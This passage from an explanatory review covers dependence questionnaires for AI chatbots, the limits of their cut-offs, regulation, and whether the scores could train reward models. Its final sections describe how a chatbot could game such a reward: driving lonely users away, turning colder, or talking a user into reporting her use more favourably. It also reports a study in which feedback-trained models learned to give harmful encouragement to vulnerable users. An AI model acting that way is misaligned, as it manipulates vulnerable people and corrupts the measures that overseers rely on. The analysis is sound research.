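Luo and colleagues applied it to 3,998 Chinese college students who had completed a 16-item nomophobia questionnaire. The statistics favoured two or three groups, and a plot of the results pointed to three. To turn the groups into a cut-off, the team used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible cut-off, this curve plots sensitivity, the share of cases that the cut-off catches, against the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. A common rule, the Youden index, picks the cut-off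 with the highest value of

sensitivity + specificity − 1

The best cut-off was 73, with a sensitivity of 0.965 and a specificity of 0.970, giving a Youden index of 0.935. The area under the curve was 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect test. At this cut-off, 28 per cent of the students probably had nomophobia. A score of 73 on the 16 items averages about 4.6 on a seven-point scale, not far above the neutral midpoint of 4.

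The cut-off's accuracy does little to show that it identifies problematic use, because students were placed in the "case" group based on their answers to the same 16 items that make up the total score. The same procedure would produce a top group and an accurate cut-off for a questionnaire about enjoying coffee, even though a high score would not indicate a problem.

Luo and colleagues looked for evidence beyond the questionnaire itself and found more severe depression and anxiety among students above the cut-off. This supports the questionnaire more than the cut-off, because if scores rise with depression, students above a different cut-off, such as 60 or 85, would also be more depressed than those below it.

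Wang and colleagues followed the same steps with the PUGAIS-8 but interpreted the result more cautiously. Their analysis divided pupils into low (55.2 per cent), moderate (37.5 per cent) and high (7.2 per cent) classes. A threshold of 20.5 on the total score identified members of the high class with an area under the curve of 0.998. They explain that this figure does not measure diagnostic or screening accuracy, because the classes and the total score come from the same answers, and they warn against using the threshold to decide who gets help.

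The team also had to judge how many classes to use. Two measures of fit kept improving up to five classes, the most the team tried. A separate test favoured three classes over two, but not two over one. The pupils may therefore differ only in degree, in which case the analysis divided a continuous range into three.

A perfect result is even more suspicious. In *Problematic Internet Use and Psychological Distress in High School Students*, researchers sorted students into moderate and problematic users by "specific behavioral criteria" and found a questionnaire cut-off that separated the two groups perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.000. Questionnaires practically never agree perfectly with an independent judgement, so the criteria probably overlapped heavily with the questionnaire.

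### Comparison with an interview

To avoid circular reasoning, someone has to decide who has a problem without looking at the questionnaire results. For the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, researchers compared scores with clinicians' diagnoses. A cut-off of 10 correctly identified 86.2 per cent of people with an anxiety disorder and 95.5 per cent of those without one.

*Criterion Validity of the Problematic Khat Use Screening Tool (PKUST-17) in Ethiopia* is a closer parallel, because khat, a stimulant leaf that people chew, has its own local habits of use. The researchers first built a questionnaire from interviews and pilot studies because they doubted that signs borrowed from alcohol and cannabis research would fit khat use. The questionnaire had no cut-off, so they set out to establish one against the DSM-5 criteria for stimulant use disorder.

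Chatbot researchers have no recognised disorder to use in this way. They could still ask two clinicians to interview the same users separately, without seeing the users' scores, and check whether the clinicians agree about who has lost control and come to harm. An interview can also establish things that a rating can't, such as whether a student missed her deadlines because of the chatbot or because she was depressed.

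An outside comparison may not produce a single cut-off. *Effects of a Dance-Based Intervention on Affective States and Self-Esteem in Adolescents* lists three proposed cut-offs for one 14-item internet-use scale with a maximum of 56: at least 18, more than 21, and 28. A teenager who scores 20 has a problem by only the first of these. A low cut-off makes sense if the next step is a conversation with a school counsellor, but a higher one is safer if the next step is treatment.

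### Why most people above a cut-off may not have the problem

When a problem is rare, even a good cut-off can flag more people without it than with it. Suppose that 1 per cent of chatbot users have a serious problem, and a questionnaire has a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. Among 10,000 users, 100 have the problem and the questionnaire flags 85 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Of the 580 people flagged, only 85, or about 15 per cent, have the problem.

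The table repeats the calculation for higher rates.

| Share of users with the problem | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flagged users who have the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 495 | 15 | 15% |
| 5% | 425 | 475 | 75 | 47% |
| 20% | 1,700 | 400 | 300 | 81% |

These assumptions are generous because they are close to the accuracy of the GAD-7, a well-established questionnaire. The internet-use scale's cut-off of 18 has a sensitivity of 79.7 per cent and a specificity of 79.4 per cent. If 1 per cent of people had the problem, only about 4 per cent of those flagged by this cut-off would have it.

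Even if the scale caught every case (perfect sensitivity), the share of flagged users who have the problem would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent in the first row. For that share to reach half, specificity would have to rise from 95 to about 99 per cent.

The same arithmetic distorts estimates of how common the problem is. In the first row, 5.8 per cent of users score above the line, almost six times the true rate. If nobody had the problem, 5 per cent would still score above it. A survey that reports only the share above a cut-off can therefore make a small or non-existent problem look sizeable.

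Screening is still useful. A clinic that interviewed only the 580 people above the cutoff would find 85 of the 100 who need help, with far less work than interviewing all 10,000. But it would be a mistake to tell all 580 that they are addicted, because 495 of them do not need help.

### The same total can mean different things

A cut-off also depends on the answer options and on the people who set it. A PCUS total of 33 is two-thirds of the way up the range in the version with four answer options. In the version with five, 33 is the midpoint, and a person could reach it by choosing the neutral answer every time.

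Vasiliu gives an impossible range of 11 to 55 for the four-option version. This could mislead a clinician, because a patient with the highest possible total would still seem able to get considerably worse.

Rescaling helps only partly. A researcher could convert a cut-off of 33 on the four-option range to about 40 on the five-option range, since both are about two-thirds of the way up. But with only four options, people who would choose a neutral answer have to lean one way or the other, and no formula can recover which way they would have leaned.

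Translations add to the difficulty. The Turkish LLM-D12 has 11 items because the researchers dropped the reverse-worded one, so its totals run from 11 to 66 instead of 12 to 72. Typical scores also differ between countries. In the Spanish sample that Tran and colleagues recruited, instrumental dependency averaged about 16, with a standard deviation of roughly 6.5. A cutoff one standard deviation above that average would be between 22 and 23, only slightly above the British average of 21.2, even though the two teams had similar recruitment criteria.

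### Keen users and addicted ones

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object to the idea of ChatGPT addiction, which they place in a long history of moral panics about new technologies. They count at least four scales that measure it, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that nobody should call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and that chatbot research has not provided this evidence. They worry that people will receive unnecessary treatment and that governments will over-regulate tools with many benefits.

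Their objection builds on a distinction between addiction and high engagement that the psychologists John Charlton and Ian Danforth drew in 2007 among players of an online game. The peripheral criteria, which keen players also met, were thinking about the game a lot, feeling a buzz from it and playing for longer and longer. The core criteria, which pointed more specifically to addiction, were conflict with the rest of life, withdrawal, relapse and letting the game dominate one's behaviour. A scale that adds both kinds together will give keen players fairly high scores even if their lives are going well.

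*Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (Maurage, Billieux and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar split in a nine-item social media scale, using answers from 190,335 pupils in 40 countries. It treated preoccupation and tolerance as peripheral and the other items as core. This model fit only slightly better than a single factor (CFI = 0.981 against 0.978), and both fit well by the usual benchmarks. The links with other measures are more informative, because core scores had weak associations with psychological and sleep problems, while peripheral scores had almost none. Billieux is an author of both papers, so an independent team should repeat the analysis.

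Charlton and Danforth's distinction matters for chatbot scales because most of them include peripheral items. The PCUS has one about constant thoughts and one about spending more and more time. Each has five answer options, so someone who builds chatbots for a living could gain eight points on the two items just by doing their job. In the CAIDS, the dimension that combines preoccupation and tolerance was almost unrelated to wellbeing, as the distinction would predict.

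Routine statistics can make it harder for a scale to separate heavy use from a problem. When Wang and colleagues shortened their scale, the first item they removed was about continuing to use AI despite trouble with other people, which is a core criterion. They kept items about increasing use, although they acknowledge that increasing use need not be a problem. The removed item's loading was 0.31, below their minimum of 0.40, but it was higher in an analysis better suited to four answer options, and that result would not have justified removing it. The item may have loaded weakly because few pupils argue with anyone about AI, which would make it more useful for finding those who do.

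Liam Satchell and colleagues made the critics' case through satire in 2021. They took items from well-known social media addiction scales, reworded them to be about spending time with friends offline, and gave them to 807 people. The "offline-friend addiction" questionnaire had a clear factor structure and gave fairly stable scores over four weeks. Under scoring rules common in social media research, 69 per cent of the participants qualified as addicted to their friends.

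The result supports the circularity objection with answers from real respondents. It doesn't show that no one has a disorder, since a scale that flags harmless behavior can also flag a real disorder. The result is particularly relevant to companion apps, because people who are fond of a chatbot will agree with many of the statements that people agree with about their friends.

### Measuring harm and failed control

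The evidence that critics ask for can be collected. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) reply that overlooking real problems also harms people. They analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots, and found symptoms in 197.

| Symptom | Number of entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
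| Preoccupation | 109 | 55.3% |
| Conflict with daily life | 63 | 32.0% |
| Failed attempts to cut back | 45 | 22.8% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19.3% |
| Use to change mood | 28 | 14.2% |

One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and no longer got excited about anything except the chats. Another reported spending whole days on stories with AI characters and neglecting schoolwork.

These accounts are good evidence that some people are harmed, but they can't show how common harm is. The researchers searched for posts using words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and nobody verified the reports of lost schoolwork. They also used Griffiths's components to classify the symptoms, which partly explains the match with addiction research. The most common symptom, preoccupation, is also the weakest evidence of harm. A rule that required all six of Griffiths's components would exclude almost everyone,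 because only 28 entries mentioned using the chatbot to change mood and the list of symptoms doesn't include tolerance. But people posting about their experiences don't work through a checklist, so some may have had symptoms they didn't mention.

Several questionnaires already include items that help separate problematic use from heavy use. The PUGAIS-8 has items on failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and worse academic performance. The six-item scale in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* also has an item on failed attempts, but averaging the answers can hide a high answer to that item. Someone who answers 5 to the items on failed control and conflict and 1 to the other four averages 2.3, less than an enthusiast who answers 3 to every item.

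A better rule would ignore the total score and require both a failure to control use and at least one specific harm. Researchers could ask whether people have tried to cut down, what happened, and what their use has harmed, then repeat the questions some months later. They could compare the answers with school grades or a partner's account. Critics and defenders of the scales could both accept this test, since it could show that few heavy users have a problem or that many do.

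The amount of use can't replace these questions. In Tran and colleagues' Spanish sample, people who used a chatbot several times a day averaged 18.0 on instrumental dependency, compared with 13.5 for those who used one less than daily. But scores varied so much within each group that a randomly chosen less-than-daily user would outscore a randomly chosen several-times-a-day user about three times in ten. The team reports that relationship dependency did not differ between these groups, but its analysis adjusted for a separate rating of frequency, which could easily hide a difference. The unadjusted averages were 14.5 for several-times-a-day users and 11.4 for less-than-daily users.

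*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for dependence in real-world chatbot conversations, also warns against confusing extensive use with dependency. Its rubric gives a rating of "none" if the person can function normally when the AI is unavailable, however much they use it. This would rightly clear a heavy user who has friends and a therapist. It could also clear someone who copes well during a short outage but has let every friendship lapse.

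### Do laws require companies to detect dependence?

China has come closest to such a requirement. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe a draft regulation from late December 2025 that targeted addiction and other psychological harms. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. It did not specify a questionnaire or a score.

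The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to Just Security, they cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style and sustain emotional interaction, but exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools. The rules therefore apply mainly to companion apps, whereas researchers have tested most chatbot scales on students who use general assistants.

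The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Measures contain specific requirements on emotional dependency and addiction prevention. Article 13, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, requires providers to promptly identify security risks to users. If regulators count dependence as such a risk, providers will have to look for it. The Measures do not appear to name a scale or cut-off, so companies would have to choose their own signs, such as long sessions, late-night use or what users write in their chats.

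Base rates would then affect many people. Suppose a companion app has 10 million users, 1 per cent of them have a serious problem, and its detection system is as accurate as the questionnaire in the worked example. It would flag 580,000 people, of whom 495,000 would not have a serious problem. A message suggesting a break would do them little harm. Suspending their accounts would be much worse, and could also distress the people who are dependent.

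New York and California regulate companion chatbots but do not require companies to detect dependence. Both states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California's law calls for evidence-based methods of measuring such thoughts, but not dependence. Both also require reminders every three hours during continued use, though in California this rule applies to minors. Companies can comply by timing sessions, but session length was a poor sign of dependence in the survey by Milton and colleagues. A woman who talks to her companion app for fifteen minutes each evening would never see a reminder, even if she had become dependent on it.

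## Can a questionnaire score become a label for a chatbot's replies?

A company could try to reduce dependence on its chatbot by training it on users' questionnaire scores, but no developer appears to have published such a method. The closest proposal, by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is for companies to offer an opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being rather than immediate approval. Volunteers would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, and companies would use the answers first to evaluate the chatbot and then, "where validated", to train it. Existing dependence scales may be good enough for the evaluation but are a poor source of labels for individual replies.

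### How a reward model learns from labels

A reward model is a program that gives each reply a number, with higher numbers for better replies. Developers usually train it on comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and the developers adjust the model until its numbers predict such choices. A common formula for the predicted chance that the rater prefers reply A to reply B is

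P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the model gives reply A a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that a rater will prefer A. If the rater picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the model can score replies that no rater has seen, and the developers train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

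Users can also supply the labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the "Love" (heart) reactions users gave to replies from Meta's assistant. Each training example contained one reply, up to ten preceding turns of conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received a heart, so the team raised the share of hearts to 10 per cent of its million examples. If those 100,000 hearts were all on different replies, they came from roughly 100 million messages.

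Heart reactions are imperfect labels. People seldom leave them on refusals, for example, so the reward model gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals. But each heart is attached to a particular reply, and Meta can collect enough of them for much of the random variation in individual reactions to average out.

A dependence score describes a person, covers weeks of use, and reflects much that happened away from the chatbot. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. If the chatbot wrote half of them, each participant's change in score would have to label about 150 replies. The roughly 150,000 labels would then come from only 981 measurements.

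### One label for a whole account

The simplest scheme does exactly that. Every reply in a user's account gets the label

label = score at the start − score at the end

A chatbot's replies could be labelled by the change in the user's score on a dependence scale, positive if the score falls and negative if it rises. Nadia and Tom are invented users who receive the same three replies and are scored from 1 to 5. Nadia's score rises from 1.5 to 2.0 in a month when she loses her job and has nobody to talk to during the day. Tom's falls from 2.0 to 1.6 after an old friend moves back to his town. The same replies would therefore be labelled negative for Nadia and positive for Tom.

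| Reply | Label in Nadia's account | Label in Tom's account | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct recipe for bread | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.05 |
| A suggestion to phone a sister | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.05 |
| A claim to understand the user better than friends do | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.05 |

Nothing in these six examples would train a reward model to prefer the recipe or the phone call to the claim about friends. That claim may even have harmed Tom. His score might have fallen to 1.5 without it, but the claim is still labeled +0.4 because his friend's return had a larger effect on the score.

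Across thousands of accounts, the effects of unrelated events, such as losing a job or regaining a friend, would partly cancel out, and a harmful kind of reply might start to show lower labels on average. But chatbots don't give replies at random, and a chatbot probably suggests therapy mainly to people who say they are struggling. Many of them will have a bad month whatever it writes. Suggestions of therapy would then get low labels, and more data would only reinforce the reward model's mistake of treating them as harmful.

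### Sharing out the score

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on ratings of whole conversations by first dividing each rating among individual utterances. It used 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 159 turns and 31 minutes, after which participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. A language model received the transcript and one listener's rating, with instructions to divide the rating among the other speaker's utterances so that the parts added up to the total. In one version, the model also received descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and facial expressions.

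Chatbots trained this way did better in human evaluations than those trained with earlier methods, including one that spread the rating evenly. The researchers trained each system only once, so luck may explain some of the advantage.

Dividing a month's change in dependence among individual replies would be much harder. A listener's smile is some evidence that they liked a remark, and the rating comes soon after the conversation. No such evidence links Nadia's score to any of the chatbot's 150 replies to her. The language model would have to guess which ones mattered, so the labels would mostly reflect its guesses rather than her questionnaire.

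Developers can also combine a late signal with immediate ones. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) describes a sales agent trained with a reward for the whole session and rules that scored every turn for repetition, length and tone. A company could write similar rules to penalize replies that discourage users from seeing friends. The chatbot would then learn mostly from the rules, and the company would still need to find out whether following them makes anyone less dependent.

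### What a change score contains

Even if the company solved the problem of dividing credit, it would still have to decide what to divide. The obvious choice, the final score, mostly reflects how people started. In Fang and colleagues' main regression, each extra point of problematic use after the first week was associated with 0.72 extra points at the end. For a woman of average age who typed to the chatbot about topics of her choice for an average time, the regression predicts a final score of 1.08 if she scored 1 after the first week and 2.53 if she scored 3. Labels based on final scores would therefore penalise the chatbot for talking to people whose use was already problematic.

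Change scores have the opposite bias. The woman who started at 1 would rise by 0.08 and the woman who started at 3 would fall by 0.47, so replies to the more troubled woman would get much better labels, even though both used the same kind of chatbot. Clifton and Clifton (2019) show in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* that change scores always correlate with starting scores, usually negatively. A company could reduce this bias by labelling each account with the difference between the user's actual final score and the one predicted from their starting score.

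Measurement error is harder to remove. Both scores contain some, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common while keeping the error in each. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the standard formula:

reliability of the change = (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores and c is the correlation between them. The trial's regression implies that c was about 0.72 for problematic use. If each score has a reliability of 0.85, the reliability of the change is

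(0.85 + 0.85 − 1.44) / (2 − 1.44) = 0.26 / 0.56 = 0.46

More than half of the variation in the change scores would then be error. Their reliability depends heavily on the reliability of the questionnaire. It would be 0.64 if each questionnaire score had a reliability of 0.90, but 0.29 if each had a reliability of 0.80.

The error in a change score is large compared with any effect a chatbot seems to have. With a standard deviation of 0.35 and a reliability of 0.85, that error has a standard deviation of 0.35 × √(2 × 0.15), or about 0.19 points. A user whose habits had not changed could easily move that far by shifting their answers one step on two of the 11 items. The differences between chatbots in the trial were at most about 0.04 points for problematic use.

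Mohiyeddini accepts that change scores can be reliable when people really change by very different amounts. But as *Beyond classical metrics* explains, they have low or undefined reliability when everyone changes equally, even if the measure is perfect. If an update made every user 0.1 points more dependent, these scores could not show which accounts contained worse replies, because every account would have the same change score. Comparing these users with people still using the old version would reveal the harm.

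Subtracting scores also works only if users interpret the questions the same way both times. Someone who reads an article about AI addiction in the third week may start to see her evening chats as a loss of control. Her score would rise even though her behaviour hadn't changed, and two surveys alone can't distinguish this from a real increase.

The trial also had no usable final score for 61 per cent of the people enrolled. Even people who kept chatting could be dropped if they took more than 72 hours to complete a survey after it was sent. Missing answers distort the results most when they are related to the outcome. If 20 of 100 users get worse by 0.5 points and the others stay the same, the true average change is 0.10. If half of those who got worse ignore the final survey and everyone else answers, the measured average is 0.06. The reward model would then have no labels for the ten accounts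 that might have been most useful for training it.

### Three ways to use the scores

Dependence scores could enter development at three points, and the demands on the data differ greatly.

| Use of the scores | What it needs | Main obstacle | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for replies | Each user's scores joined to their chats, and a way to share out credit | One noisy score covers a month of replies | No |
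| Training a classifier that labels conversations | Scores and chats from many volunteers, and accurate predictions for other users | Chats may reveal little about dependence | Not yet |
| Comparing whole versions of a chatbot | Random assignment and thousands of completed surveys | Missing answers and long waits | Yes, for differences in average scores |

### Training a classifier on the scores

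A company could train a classifier to predict volunteers' questionnaire scores from their conversations, then use its predictions as labels for other users' conversations. A few thousand questionnaires could produce labels for millions of conversations this way.

The predictions would have to be accurate, but OpenAI's existing classifiers showed no clear link with participants' initial dependence scores in the trial. Those classifiers follow written instructions rather than learning from questionnaire scores, so a classifier trained on those scores might do better. However, it might also learn to recognise lonely or distressed users, and would then label good replies as bad because the person who received them was unhappy.

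One method that Anderson and colleagues propose, a value model, could reduce that problem. It predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Developers could run it before and after each reply and treat the difference as that reply's contribution. If the predicted rise in dependence is 0.10 before a reply and 0.14 after it, the reply gets a label of −0.04. The user's unhappiness affects both predictions, so it largely cancels out. But the predictions would have to be accurate enough to make a difference of 0.04 meaningful, and nobody has shown that a model can predict dependence that accurately from chat logs.

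The same proposal includes two methods. The easier one scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging users to consider another person's perspective or comforting them without endorsing their version of events. Researchers would first have to check that this behaviour leads to better outcomes. The harder one compares whole conversations and favours those that leave people with less regret, which requires collecting outcomes over time.

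For evaluation, the proposal recommends using questionnaires on flourishing and life satisfaction at the level of a study. It does not recommend turning a dependence scale into labels for replies. It lists reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions as a warning sign that a chatbot should respond to during use, for instance by slowing the conversation down or pointing out the pattern.

### Comparing whole versions

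A randomised test avoids having to work out which replies affected a user's score. The company randomly gives some users the current version and others a new one, surveys both groups a month later, and compares the averages. Outside events that affect scores, such as a lost job or a friend's return, will be about equally common in both groups, and errors in individual scores largely average out. The developers use the result to decide whether to release the new version, without labelling any replies.

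Such tests need many people because the differences are small. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the usual formula for comparing two groups' final scores:

people per group = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one of the stated size. For a difference of 0.03 points and a standard deviation of 0.35, roughly the figures for problematic use in the ChatGPT trial, the calculation is

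2 × 0.35² × 7.84 / 0.03² ≈ 2,130

The company would need about 2,130 people in each group, or 4,260 in total. Adjusting for starting scores reduces this number because it removes differences that existed before the test. The number needed is multiplied by 1 − c², where c is again the correlation between starting and final scores. With the trial's correlation of about 0.72, the company would need roughly 1,030 people per group. Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.50 across 20 health trials, which would mean 1,600 per group. If only 39 per cent of participants finish, as in the ChatGPT trial, the company would have to enrol about 2,700 people per group even with the higher correlation.

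A large chatbot company could do that. Meta tested, on live users, models trained to earn heart reactions, with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent when the heart reward had a moderate weight in training and by 28 per cent when it had a heavier one. Such results could also be predicted, because across ten earlier versions the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts among real users. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the assistant, can be much harder to model. Dependence after a month is probably such a signal, so the company would have to wait for the surveys.

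An average can also hide rare but serious harm. If a new version raised scores by two points for one user in 100 and didn't affect the rest, the average would rise by only 0.02. Detecting that rise would take about 4,800 people per group before any adjustment. Companies should also count the people whose scores rise sharply, and check whether either version has more missing surveys, because a version that led its most troubled users to skip the survey would look safer than it is.

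Randomised tests could eventually help to produce labels too. A company could vary one chatbot behaviour at a time, such as suggesting contact with a friend when someone mentions feeling lonely. If that behaviour lowered users' dependence scores in repeated tests, the company would have grounds for labelling that kind of reply as good in similar situations. Raters or a classifier could then identify such replies in individual conversations. This seems the most promising route from a score to a label, though each behaviour would need its own large test.

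### Consent and privacy

Dependence questionnaires ask about anxiety, lost sleep and secrets kept from family, and the scores are useful as labels only if a company can link each person's answers to what they wrote to the chatbot. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial explicitly agreed to let researchers analyse their individual data and conversations. An ethics board approved the study, and OpenAI removed identifying details before sending the data to MIT. People who agree to such research have not necessarily agreed to let a company train a commercial product on their answers, so the company would need to ask for that permission separately and leave them free to refuse.

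OpenAI kept less data in its study of ordinary accounts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* explains that the company linked pop-up survey answers to internal user identifiers but stored only the classifiers' results, not the conversations. To train a reward model on dependence scores, a company would have to keep the conversations, or at least use them together with the scores. Removing names offers limited protection, since a month of chats may reveal a person's job, town and illnesses. The chats may also describe partners and friends who never agreed to this use.

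Withdrawing consent is also difficult. A company can delete someone's answers from its files, but a model already trained on them will still be influenced by them unless the company retrains it. Users should know this before they agree. European data protection law allows companies to use health data only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent, and answers about anxiety and loss of control may well count as health data.

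Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection that long-term measurement is too noisy and too intrusive to train on. They agree that follow-ups can be biased and could encourage surveillance, and they call for opt-in measures that collect as little as possible. They also point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which may affect people's lives in ways nobody checks. This is a good argument for measuring long-term outcomes but a weaker one for using them as labels, because storing a month of private conversations beside a mental-health questionnaire is hard to reconcile with collecting as little as possible. A user who fears losing her companion also has a reason to understate her dependence.

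Comparing versions of a chatbot requires much less information. The researchers need to know which version each person used and how they answered the questionnaire, but they don't need to read or store any conversations. A university could collect the answers and give the company only the average scores and the number of people whose scores got much worse.

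## What would a chatbot learn if rewarded for lower dependence scores?

A chatbot rewarded for lowering users' dependence scores might learn to help people keep control of their use. It might also learn to discourage lonely people from using it, give worse answers or convince users that they have no problem, because each of these can lower a score. No published study has tested this, so the evidence comes from chatbots trained on other kinds of user feedback and from social media companies that survey their users.

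### The case for trying

Companies often judge a product by how frequently people return and how long they stay. Suppose two women each open a chatbot ten times a day. One is planning her wedding and enjoying it. The other has promised herself every morning for a month that she will stop using it, and has dropped her evening class. Training that rewards use would reward the chatbot equally for both. A dependence questionnaire could distinguish them because it covers failed attempts to cut down and neglected activities.

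Usage figures may even favour people with a problem. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) combined a survey of 20,505 American users with four weeks of server records. The researchers, who worked at Facebook, called use problematic if a person reported both serious harm (to sleep, relationships, work or life in general) and trouble with control or preoccupation. About 3.1 per cent met this definition. They spent 21.6 per cent more time on Facebook than similar users and responded to a larger share of their notifications. They were also 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts, perhaps to regain control.

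This group rated their time on Facebook as 9.1 per cent more valuable than the others did, so asking people whether they valued Facebook would not have revealed the problem. A dependence score could therefore be a useful check on measures of usage and satisfaction, but difficulties arise when a chatbot is trained to lower it.

### Four ways to lower a score without helping anyone

Training makes a chatbot's replies more likely if lower dependence scores tend to follow them, whatever the reason. The chatbot can therefore learn to exploit the questionnaire without knowing about it.

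A chatbot could lower its average dependence score by driving lonely users away. Suppose 10 of its 100 users are lonely and average 3 on the PCUS, while the other 90 average 1.2. The overall average is 1.38. If brusque replies drive away five of the lonely users before the final survey, the average falls to about 1.29, although nobody's score has changed. This drop is twice the largest difference between chatbots in the four-week ChatGPT trial. Surveying the five who left would not solve the problem, because they would probably report little dependence on a chatbot they no longer use, and the replies that drove them away would then be labeled as good.

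A chatbot could also lower scores by becoming colder or less useful to everyone. Two of the 11 PCUS items are about time, and people are unlikely to spend more and more time on an assistant that gets recipes wrong. A colder chatbot would relieve less loneliness, since feeling heard explained much of the relief in the experiments with AI companions.

A third way to lower scores is to persuade users to describe their use more favourably. At one in the morning, an invented user, Leila, types, "I said I'd log off at eleven. That's the third night running." The chatbot asks whether she enjoys their chats, and she says she does. "Then I wouldn't call it a failure," it replies. "You changed your mind. People stay up late with good novels too." Leila feels better and stays until two. At the end of the month, she is sleeping no better, but she gives the lowest answer to the PCUS item about failing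 to cut down instead of the middle one she would otherwise have chosen. This lowers her average score by 0.18 points.

Such reassurance is sometimes right, for example when an alarming article has made someone worry about harmless use, but the score can't show whether it is. People's beliefs also seem to affect what they report. *Mindsets Matter* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2022) found that the link between time on Facebook and well-being depended on what people believed about Facebook. Those beliefs made more difference to the link when people estimated their own time than when the figure came from server logs.

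Finally, emotional dependence could fall while cognitive reliance grows. For example, a chatbot rewarded for lower craving scores might stop sympathising with a man who has quarrelled with his brother, and instead tell him what to do and write the apology for him. After a few months he may no longer miss the chatbot's company, but he may consult it before every difficult conversation. Only a scale that scores emotional dependence and cognitive reliance separately, as the LLM-D12 does, would show the change.

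Coldness and uselessness are probably the easiest of these behaviors to learn, because they would lower many users' scores even if the chatbot knows nothing about those users. But most people in the ChatGPT trial scored near the minimum, so a reward for lowering scores would depend mainly on how the chatbot treated the few people with high scores, who may also be the most vulnerable.

### When the topic gets the blame

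Vulnerable people may get worse scores whatever a chatbot says to them. In the Facebook survey, people who had recently gone through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use, and those who had moved to a new city were about twice as likely. Cheng, Burke and Davis could not tell why. A breakup might change how people use Facebook or make them judge their habits more harshly, and problematic use might also contribute to a breakup.

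If the same were true of chatbots, conversations about breakups would precede bad scores more often than other conversations, even if every reply were excellent. A reward model trained on those scores could learn to penalize the topic, and replies that engage with it more could lose more reward than replies that engage with it less. The penalty would be harmless only if it were equal for every possible reply to a message, because it then wouldn't change which reply the chatbot learns to give.

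Suppose a man writes that his wife has left and he can't face cooking. One reply asks how he is coping, and another gives him a recipe for a single serving. The reward model might score the recipe higher, because recipes appear mostly in the chats of people who are doing fine. The chatbot would then learn to change the subject when people mention their troubles. This is an inference from how reward models learn, and the Facebook researchers did not test it.

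The chatbot could also learn to avoid talking about dependence. People with problematic use were 2.1 times as likely to have seen posts or comments about phone or social media addiction. They may have looked for such posts, or the posts may have made them think about their own habits. A chatbot that asks, "You wanted to cut down. How is that going?" might similarly prompt people to report their difficulties more honestly, which would raise their scores and make a helpful question look harmful.

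Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), a set of notes on the company's own research, gives similar warnings. Answers may reflect media narratives about social media, and poor sleep may lead people to use Facebook rather than result from it. Some questions presume a problem, such as how often people find it difficult to manage their time on Facebook. Meta has an interest in playing down findings of problematic use, but independent critics of addiction scales raise much the same objections.

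Adjusting for each user's starting score would remove some of the lasting differences between people, but not the effects of later events, such as a breakup in the second week. Randomly varying how the chatbot responds to similar messages would address both problems.

### What happened when developers trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this kind of training, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Some of these users rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

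The team then made only 2 per cent of the users responsive to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and give them such encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers had generally described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot, but they report that the result did not depend on these descriptions.

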